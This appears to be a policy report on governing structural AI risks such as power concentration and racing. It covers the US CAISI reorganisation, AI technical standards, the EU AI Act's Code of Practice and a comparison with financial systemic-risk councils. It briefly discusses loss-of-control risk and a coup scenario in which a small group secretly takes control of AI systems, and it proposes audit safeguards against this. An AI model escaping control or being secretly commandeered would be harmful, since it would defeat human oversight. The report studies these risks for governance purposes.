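Officials defending turf, as Wilson and Busuioc describe it, would claim tasks close to their core mission, keep rivals at a distance and turn down unfamiliar work. The NSA's new role fits the first prediction, since breaking into and protecting computer systems is what the agency knows best. But Trump assigned the role, and there is no public evidence that the NSA lobbied for it. The Treasury's job of coordinating software repairs fits less well, though banks are frequent targets for hackers.

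Lutnick's invitation to two White House officials to help run the centre counts against the turf explanation, because a secretary determined to guard his turf would be unlikely to make it. He may have been giving way to pressure, though, in which case the offer is weak evidence of what he wanted. Niskanen's theory predicts that agencies will seek bigger budgets, but Commerce did not visibly lead the push for one. Obernolte pressed for more money, as did OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests.

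The prediction about unfamiliar work is untested, because there is no public case of an agency being offered responsibility for power concentration or racing and refusing it. The agencies' silence on these risks fits several of the theories equally well.

The rival explanation is that the White House took control, as it often does when an issue becomes urgent. Once a model could find and exploit software flaws unusually well, the president had good reason to involve the NSA and keep some results secret. A White House official gave The Information a similar explanation in October, when the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House under Kratsios and Cairncross, saying that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. By November, staff had been asked to report informally to the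 White House, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Centralisation explains the overall direction better than a fight over turf does, because control moved towards the White House at almost every step. But if the reports about Burns are right, he lost his job because of a quarrel with his former employer, which had little to do with coordination. Security concerns alone also don't easily explain why CAISI could publish a report on a Chinese model's cyber abilities while pausing other reports. A defender of the security explanation could reply that anyone can already test a downloadable Chinese model, whereas reports on unreleased American models might expose weaknesses or company secrets. That distinction is reasonable, but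 officials have not publicly confirmed that they applied it.

Buzbee's theory also fits how officials have responded to different AI risks. The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security received new duties within two months of a visible jump in AI's hacking ability. Power concentration and racing have produced no comparable shock, so officials have had less to gain from taking responsibility for them.

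The two main explanations point to different remedies. If turf is the obstacle, Congress could make structural risks a distinctive part of one agency's job, giving its officials a reason to want the work. If the White House is setting the agenda, an agency's own wishes matter less, and Congress would need to put the duty in a statute, which the president could not change by order. Obernolte's bill could provide the legal basis, but Congress would still have to add the duty.

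## Why can technical standards not cover these risks?

A technical standard works when one organisation can meet a requirement and somebody else can check the result. Power concentration does not suit this method because it involves a whole market or state, which no single company can correct. Racing is easier to write a standard for, since a company can commit to a minimum amount of testing, but none of the main AI standards is designed to set one.

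### How standards work

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A standard might require the software to log every ranking and the company to keep the logs for six months. An auditor can open the logs and see whether the company complied. A requirement to treat applicants justly would be much less useful, because two honest auditors could disagree about what it means.

Work on a standard starts with a scope, which defines what the document covers and who should use it. A committee of experts then writes the requirements. Members aim for consensus, which for ISO means that no important group keeps opposing a major point, even if not everyone agrees. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft, and the committee revises it before a final vote. A company then shows that it meets the standard through a conformity assessment, which it may do itself or need an outside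 auditor to do, depending on the standard and the law.

Companies can usually ignore a standard, but some standards gain legal weight. Since 1985, one common type of EU product law has stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission described this system in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Commission officials check each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that an authority that thinks such a company is breaking the law has to prove it, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

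According to the officials' checklist, tests should be reproducible and let companies demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Lawmakers can depart from this last principle. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, to have a quality management system, and a standard for that duty has to cover the company itself. But a limit on how much of the market a company may control would go well beyond that duty.

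### What the main AI standards examine

| Document | What it examines | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles the risks of AI it builds or uses | Published 2023, voluntary, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | Published 2023, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The effects of an AI system on people and society | Published 2025, guidance only |
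| EN 18286 | Quality management at providers of AI systems | Published, with legal weight under the AI Act |
| prEN 18228 | Risks of an AI system to health, safety and fundamental rights | Draft |

Congress called for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework defines harm broadly, including harm to society and risks that are "systemic", in the loose sense of widespread. It is intended for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. They assign responsibility for AI risks, identify the risks in context, measure them and decide how to respond, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A developer could list its own growing power as a risk to society. But the framework is voluntary, and the developer would choose the response and would be unlikely to give up customers.

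The framework has a basis in law, but its contents are still open to political pressure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

ISO/IEC 42001 describes the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its work with AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, and a careful assessor could discuss power concentration as an effect on society. But the assessment would cover only one system's contribution, and neither document makes anyone responsible for combining the assessments of competing companies.

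The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty and rejected it, partly because of "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'". ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a rival's earlier release is a risk to a company, and one way to manage it is to work faster. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 also have to consider effects on society, so the standard doesn't recommend racing, but it doesn't treat the race between companies as the problem.

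For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. None of the ten is about the structure of the AI market. The Commission did mention competition in a draft of the request, but in the sense that the standards should support a level playing field, particularly for smaller AI companies.

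The quality management standard, EN 18286, came first. It covers governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

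The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is more relevant to structural risks. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* describes a process in which a provider identifies the hazards of an AI system, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. Some political harms could count as harms to fundamental rights, for instance if a system unlawfully kept people from voting. But the provider looks only at risks from its own system, so the process misses risks from a race or a concentrated market, which have no single provider. DIN, the German standards body, notes that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft does not specify acceptable levels.

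All this work is late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only EN 18286. The missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most of those rules had been due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

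The delay is itself a small governance failure, because lawmakers made their rules depend on standards that a committee could not finish in time. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

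### Trying to write a standard for power concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. If four AI developers have shares of 35, 30, 20 and 15%, the index is

35² + 30² + 20² + 15² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225 = 2,750

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so a standards committee might begin with a clause that the index must not exceed 1,800.

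A market can fail the clause even when every firm's model passes every product test, because the index is calculated only from market shares. Suppose auditors test the four developers' models for accuracy, security and bias, and all four pass. The index is 2,750. If one model fails and its engineers repair it, the index is still 2,750 as long as customers don't switch developers.

The committee would also have to say who must correct the failure. The largest developer seems the obvious choice, so suppose it gives up ten percentage points. The result depends on where its customers go:

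| Change | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35, 30, 20, 15 | 2,750 |
| They go to the smallest developer | 25, 30, 20, 25 | 2,550 |
| They go to the second largest | 25, 40, 20, 15 | 2,850 |

If the market leader's customers go to the second-largest company, the market becomes more concentrated even though the leader followed its instructions. The leader cannot choose which rival its customers prefer.

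Four developers with equal 25% shares would still fail the clause, because the index would be 2,500 and the clause requires it to be below 1,800. With n equal firms the index is 10,000/n, so the market needs at least six developers. The committee could wait for two more to enter the market, but only a court or a legislature could break up the existing ones.

The committee might replace the index with a cap on each developer's share, which would at least identify who was breaking the rule. With a cap of 25%, the two largest developers would fail. To comply, they would have to turn customers away or raise prices until enough customers left. If competitors agreed on such limits among themselves, they would be sharing out the market, which competition law forbids. A legislature could impose the cap, and a standard could then set out how to count, for example, computing power, revenue or users,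 which may give very different shares. But the law would still have to make the decision to limit the companies' size.

A third draft might require each developer to assess how its products affect the distribution of power and to publish the assessment. An auditor could check that the assessment exists and covers the right subjects. Regulators might learn something from the assessments, but all four developers could comply without changing the index.

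A demanding product standard might even increase concentration. If the smallest developer cannot afford the tests and leaves the market, and its customers divide equally among the other three, their shares become 40, 35 and 25% and the concentration index rises to 3,450. Safer products may justify this increase, but a committee that looks only at products would not notice it.

Like competition law, the index also leaves out political power.

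### Obstacles within standards bodies

ISO's competition law guidelines would leave a committee on power concentration unable to discuss much of its subject. Competing companies send experts to the same meetings, which is risky under competition law, so the guidelines warn committee members off subjects such as prices, customers and market shares. These rules protect against cartels, so people who worry about concentrated power should not want to abolish them.

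The need for consensus is another obstacle. In the example, the two largest developers control 65% of the market and would lose the most from a cap. If their experts kept opposing it, the committee would struggle to declare a consensus, whatever the other members thought.

JTC 21 has also had little room for new subjects. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone every proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. In practice, the responsible working group must deal with all the comments before the pause ends. DIN (2026) accepted comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, so the pause has probably not ended for the group writing it. This looks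 more like Biber's overloaded agency, which puts its effort into the tasks that others can measure, than like a dispute over jurisdiction.

Participation in AI standard-setting is uneven, though how uneven is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the process. The European Commission replied that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. This figure is hard to check because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent.

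Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. But experts may need to attend meetings for years, which is easier for a large technology company than for a charity. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, including those for AI.

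The effort to catch up may narrow participation further. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus.

### Who should make the value judgements?

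*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. A committee that decides how much bias is tolerable in a hiring system is making a value judgement, even if it expresses its decision as an error rate. On this view, such choices belong to institutions that answer to the public.

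The European Commission (2025) partly accepts this point, writing that fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. It defends the process on the grounds that officials check the finished standards against the law, that anyone can comment on the drafts, and that the European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after its citation. It also argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

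These safeguards exist, but they come late. EU courts treat a cited standard as part of EU law, and the public has a right to read it. The Commission holds that this right does not extend to minutes and working documents, so outsiders may never learn which arguments prevailed. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. But two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

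The risk management draft avoids one version of the criticism by letting each provider set its own acceptable level of risk. A company with a commercial interest in the answer then decides how much harm people should tolerate, instead of the committee. This would be a poor arrangement for structural risks, because a developer would be deciding how much power it could safely have.

Practitioners disagree about how political standards should be. At an April 2026 meeting of officials and experts, summarised in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), one participant argued that standards are strong because they are not political instruments, and that writing human rights into them would weaken the agreement between countries they depend on. Others replied that standards must respect human rights and constitutional commitments. Addressing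 power concentration in standards would strain that agreement even more, because governments that readily agree on how to test a model's accuracy may disagree completely about how much power a company or a president should have.

### What standards can do indirectly

Standards can still help address structural risks. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) argued that international standards could spread safe practices among AI developers and build trust between them and between states. Cihon noted that standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and that governments and customers can enforce voluntary standards. But he also warned that the AI standards then in development focused mainly on market efficiency and ethics and might miss wider goals. Four indirect uses of standards seem promising, though each exists only in part.

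If companies reported accidents and near misses in a common format that included deadline pressure, analysts could see whether rushed releases were causing harm. An institute would then have some of the evidence it now lacks on whether a race is shortening safety tests. EU quality management standards are meant to cover monitoring after a product's release, and the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7, has a voluntary reporting framework on risk management. But shared terms are still missing, and Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the April meeting wanted common definitions to distinguish near misses from failures.

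A company can make someone outside the product team responsible for telling the board when a launch date has cut into testing. EN 18286 covers governance at providers of high-risk systems, but an EU code of practice, rather than a standard, sets out the detailed expectations for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements could make it harder for executives to ignore the effects of a race, but they don't give executives a way to stop their rivals.

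To make it harder for a small group to take secret control of AI systems, as in the coup scenario, a standard could require two people to approve any change to a powerful system's basic instructions, and a record of the change that neither can alter. This suits a standard much better than a limit on market share does, because one organisation can do it and an auditor can check it. JTC 21 is working on logging for high-risk systems, but a log of how a hiring tool ranked applicants does not show who could secretly change its instructions. The published scopes of the five documents in the first table include no requirement for a record of who can command a system. Such a record would also be weakest when it was most needed, since people who had seized control of a state might control the auditors too.

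A minimum testing period for all developers would address racing directly. Suppose a developer could earn an extra €30 million by cutting its testing from eight weeks to three, but would lose a safety certificate that brings in €20 million from cautious customers. It would still come out €10 million ahead by cutting the tests. If the law required the certificate for selling the model, and losing it would cost €50 million, the developer would do better to test for the full eight weeks. It would also have less to fear from waiting, because its rivals would face the same penalty.

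An open standard with a public purpose may be easier to defend under competition law than a private pact between four companies, although a committee that discussed release dates would still need careful legal advice. The standard's minimum requirements could also be too low, since a committee that needs everyone's agreement may settle for what its least careful member already does.

Existing EU standards provide only a small part of such a floor. EN 18286 sets common requirements for quality management, but two competing companies could both conform to the draft risk standard while accepting different levels of risk. Both documents are for high-risk AI systems, whereas the race that worries most critics is between developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for those models, but according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any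 by October 2026.

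## What became of the EU's open-ended definition of systemic risk?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a legal term broad enough to cover some structural risks. A group of independent experts then wrote a code of practice on how to comply. Between November 2024 and July 2025, they cut the list of risks that every developer must address from six to four: loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Developers have to look for other risks themselves. The examples they must consider include concentration of power, but not governance failure or racing between developers.

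### The definition, part by part

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as models improve.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can come from how widely people use the models, or from harm to fundamental rights, to public health, safety or security, or to "the society as a whole".
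- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and on to their customers.

The EU's definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm, so a risk can qualify before any harm occurs. CAISI, by contrast, focuses on "demonstrable" risks.

Suppose a new model can do most of the work of a government ministry, including the legal checks officials used to make before carrying out a minister's order. If older models could not do this, the danger of unchecked ministers is specific to high-impact capabilities. Losing a check on government affects society as a whole, and the danger can spread if software companies sell products built on the model to many ministries. The definition would then probably cover part of the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

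The legal text in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers of such models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. The British and American security institutes have no comparable power.

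### Which structural risks does it cover?

Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risks. They include harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, as well as an event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. The recital also links systemic risk to how widely people use a model and how its developer releases it (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 110*).

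The definition's scope depends largely on how the words "specific to" are read. A strict reading excludes any risk that weaker models also pose. If every town hall in a country came to depend on one cheap, older model, the effect on society could be large, but it would have little to do with high-impact capabilities. Risks that the newest models make much worse would count under a looser reading. Applying the definition to five structural problems gives mixed results, some of which lawyers could dispute.

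| Situation | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems replace officials who could refuse an unlawful order | Probably | The danger depends on what the newest models can do |
| Many AI agents together set off a market crash | Probably | Recital 110 mentions interactions and chain reactions |
| Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity | No | Ownership is not a capability of a model |
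| Developers cut safety tests to beat their rivals | Indirectly | The Act covers dangers from the rushed model, but not the rivalry |
| A regulator has too few staff to check the models | No | The risk does not come from a model |

Racing is the least clear of these. Developers must assess both systemic risks and their sources, including risks that stem from a model's development. The second draft of the code defined a source broadly enough to include people's "intentions or activities", which arguably covers pressure from a competitor. But the code's lists of sources mostly cover a model's abilities, tendencies and release conditions. A developer could add competitive pressure to these open-ended lists, but it would be volunteering evidence that it had rushed.

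### From six named risks to four

The Act left the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (the think tank CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*), and the final version followed on 10 July 2025 (the law firm DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, describes the Code as the default way to show compliance in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Code may also fill the gap until harmonised standards exist.

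The AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, choosing them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on company governance. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

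In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Version | Risks every signatory must address | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Developers "may" identify more |
| Second draft, winter 2024–25 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human oversight, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination | Developers must consider a list that includes reliance on a few models, economic stability and human agency |
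| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | A list for "potential consideration" includes financial stability and democratic processes |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must draw on a list that includes economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power |

The European Commission's first draft named automated AI research as a risk because it could "greatly increase the pace of AI development". Of the risks on the main list, this was the closest to racing between rival companies, although the concern was that AI would speed up its own development. The drafters later moved it into the category for loss of human oversight, which the third draft went back to calling loss of control.

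They also narrowed the manipulation category. In November 2024 it included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Knowledge could become more uniform because millions of people put their questions to the same few chatbots, even if no one is trying to mislead them. The final version covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which is closer to misuse than to a structural risk.

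The third draft dropped discrimination from the main list, but it is still among the examples of other risks. The lists no longer include two broader concerns, human agency and the danger of a single point of failure when a whole system relies on a few models. The latter was the second draft's nearest equivalent to market concentration.

None of the three drafts named concentration of power in their lists of risks, but it appears in the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. So although the drafters shortened the main list, they broadened the secondary list in at least one respect. They also made the wording about other risks firmer than in the first draft, where looking for them was optional.

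### Why the drafters narrowed the main list

The drafters removed risks from the list mainly because of the Act itself. In the European Commission's third draft, they explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better. They cited the Act's own chapters on AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which restrains dominant digital companies).

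This argument is convincing for discrimination. A simple program can reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, so the harm does not depend on the most advanced models, and the Act has separate rules for hiring systems. The argument is less convincing for concentrated power. A law on market dominance may limit how a large AI company treats its competitors, but it would not help if a president replaced reluctant officials with obedient AI systems.

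Measurability is a stronger reason. For each of the four main risks, a developer must define measurable levels of danger in terms of model capabilities, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. The third draft's example for hacking was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Testers can design exercises to measure how close a model is to that level.

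A similar level for concentration of power might be the ability to do 80% of a finance ministry's work. Testers could measure this too, but the result would be a poor measure of the danger. One country might use the model to replace every official who could block an illegal payment, and so lose a check on its government, while another might keep that check by using the same model but requiring people to approve each payment.

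People who commented on the second draft pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. The drafters responded by asking developers to forecast only dangerous capabilities. They also made measurable levels optional for risks outside the main list, and the final Code lets developers use other criteria for those risks if levels are unsuitable. Poor measurability is therefore a reason to keep concentration of power off the main list, but it does not excuse developers from considering that risk.

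A developer also has limited control over structural risks. One of the second draft's criteria for choosing risks was whether model providers could meaningfully assess them. The drafters recognised that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

Suppose a country's government becomes much less dependent on its citizens once AI systems do half of its administrative work. Ten developers supply models that each do 6% of the work, or 60% in total. If any one of them withdrew, the total would still be 54%, and its rivals would probably take over its customers. Each developer could truthfully report that withdrawing its model would not prevent the harm. Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold its model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. None of these steps would prevent the harm unless several developers took them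 together.

A company facing enforcement also needs to know what the law requires of it. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and that parts of the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. With an open-ended list, one developer might spend six months studying its model's effect on democracy while a rival wrote two pages, and both could claim to have complied, which would put the more careful company at a competitive disadvantage.

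### Who wanted a broader or narrower approach?

It is hard to tell which companies or groups pressed for the changes, because the drafters' explanations refer only to "stakeholder feedback". In a statement published with the final chapter on safety and security, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that the rules for systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or refine the threshold and to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

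This would spare smaller companies from rules meant for the largest developers. It would also make the strict reading of "specific to" more likely to prevail, and that reading leaves out structural risks that come from the wide use of ordinary models.

The same experts who recommended a narrow scope for developers also worried about gaps in the AI Office's own work. They wrote that its staff were excellent but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a foresight unit, a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and an expansion of the AI safety unit to 100 staff. They described the foresight unit's task mainly as following technical progress, but it could also study racing and the ownership of computing power, which developers have little ability or incentive to assess.

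In mid-2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued for broader governance across many policy areas, which could go well beyond a longer list of risks in one code. Its analysis, *The closing window for AI governance*, lists power concentration, labour market disruption, defence and the environment among the subjects outside the Act's scope. This overstates the gap, since the final Code requires developers to consider both concentration of power and risks to the environment. But the think tank is right about much of the problem, because the Code covers only the part of these risks that comes from the capabilities of advanced models.

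There is also a legal argument for a broad definition. EU legislators included effects on society as a whole, and a voluntary code cannot repeal those words. The third draft's preamble accordingly stated that a gap in the Code does not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The drafters had good reasons not to require a capability test for concentrated power, but those reasons do not justify leaving the risk unexamined, and the final Code still provides for examining it. The difficulty with racing comes more from the Act than from the Code, because the Act regulates models and their developers one at a time.

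### How developers must look for other risks

The Safety and Security chapter sets out the search for risks beyond the main four, which a developer must complete before it puts a model on the market:

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It must draw on the Code's examples, including concentration of power, and take account of past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.
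2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. To qualify as systemic, a risk must meet the three conditions in the Act's definition. Speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause great harm count as additional signs.
3. It decides which risks are systemic.
4. For each of those, it writes scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if the answer is yes.

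A developer could start with concentration of power on its list of risks and drop it at the third step, for instance by arguing that customers could concentrate power just as easily with an older model. This may be a fair conclusion, but the developer also has an incentive to reach it, because every risk that stays on the list requires more analysis and might delay the release. That incentive is strongest for a company racing a rival.

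The AI Office checks this work. Developers must give it a report by the time a model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if they are acting in good faith and send an interim report first. They can remove information only if national security law requires it. The report must describe how the developer searched for other risks, so officials should be able to see whether the search was serious. But the Code does not expressly require developers to explain separately why they rejected each risk. If a developer wrote only one sentence on concentration of power, an official would have to decide whether to ask for more.

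The AI Office can also influence developers' search for risks before it begins. Its staff could publish a paper on how advanced models might weaken checks on government, and every signatory would have to consider it when compiling its list, because developers must take account of relevant information from the Office. This would take officials with the time and will to write the paper, but no new law or revision of the Code. The Office could pass on the views of its scientific panel in the same way, or endorse the international network of AI institutes as a source.

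Outsiders see much less than the AI Office. Developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. A company may therefore have considered concentration of power even if its published framework doesn't mention it. A mention is also weak evidence that the company dealt with the risk in any depth. In Franklin's review, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies scored little or no better than a bare mention in the category that includes concentration among AI developers.

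The Code may also attract readers mainly interested in catastrophes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It wrote the example for a hypothetical developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". Real developers may interpret the Code differently, but one that follows such a template could easily assume that it only needs to address the four main risks.

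An outsider could judge the search by how the AI Office responds when a developer rejects a structural risk for a poor reason. The broad wording would have practical effect if the Office demanded a better assessment and withheld its approval of the developer's compliance until it received one. If officials routinely accepted one-sentence rejections, every developer could formally complete the search and it would still add little to the four named risks.

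### The Digital Services Act's broader list

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess four groups of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to people's well-being, including that of children. The article lists harms to society, whereas the AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts with a model's capabilities.

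This makes Article 34 broader in one respect, because it covers risks from the design and use of a service, however sophisticated its technology is. If a social network's simple recommendation program shows voters mostly false stories before an election, the network cannot ignore the problem just because more advanced programs exist. Under the AI Act, a developer could argue that the same harm was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

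Article 34 also shows that legislators can require companies to examine diffuse harms that are hard to measure. Platforms have to assess their effect on public debate, even though nobody can express its health as a single test score. The AI Act could have included a similar list of harms for general-purpose models, including concentration of power. Developers would still have disagreed about how to measure it, but they could not have left it out of their assessments by deciding that it was not systemic.

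The Digital Services Act, however, only partly addresses the risks that the Code's drafters removed. It applies to platforms and search engines, so it would not cover a company that supplies AI systems directly to ministries or armies. It also has each company assess its own service, so a platform must examine how its recommendations could affect an election, but Article 34 does not require it to assess the combined political influence of the few companies that own the largest platforms.

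## Did systemic-risk councils close the gaps in finance?

Systemic-risk councils closed some of the gaps. A council brings several regulators together to watch for dangers to the financial system that none of them oversees alone. The United States, the European Union and Britain each created one after the 2008 crisis. Officials now have a duty to watch the system as a whole, and they have found dangers that individual regulators had missed. But the councils have changed much less, especially where a change needed another agency's consent or the chair's support.

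### AIG and the gap before 2008

The collapse of American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurance company, centred on credit default swaps sold by a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. These contracts protected the buyer against losses on a bond, but they were not ordinary insurance. For example, a bank holding a mortgage bond worth $100 million could pay AIG a small yearly fee to cover the loss if the bond defaulted. Many contracts also let the buyer demand cash as security if the bond's price fell or AIG's credit rating dropped. If the price fell to $80 million, AIG might have to hand over $20 million at once, even though the bond had not defaulted.

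In 2008 mortgage bonds lost value across the market, and many banks demanded collateral from AIG, an insurer, at the same time. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion because its failure would have caused heavy losses at banks around the world.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which mainly regulated savings banks, was the federal supervisor of the whole AIG group because AIG owned a savings bank. According to OTS testimony (2010), that bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of what the group had owned before the crisis. In an interview for ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*, C.K. Lee, who ran the team responsible for AIG, said "We missed the impact" of the collateral terms. In August 2008 OTS officials were still "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash, according to the Financial Crisis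 Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York disagreed, but they did not supervise AIG.

This was only partly a regulatory gap. OTS had a duty to keep the group sound, and its acting director, Scott Polakoff, admitted to Congress that it had "focused too narrowly" on some parts of the business. CBS News took his testimony to mean that the agency had the staff, expertise and authority to restrain AIG. The commission also thought OTS had failed to use its authority effectively. But Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011) recounts that the commission put much of the blame on the deregulation of swaps, which had left federal and state regulators without the authority to require sellers to hold enough capital.

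Office of Thrift Supervision staff were supposed to assess whether AIG would survive, but no authority had to assess how its failure would affect everyone else, including which banks would fail as a result.

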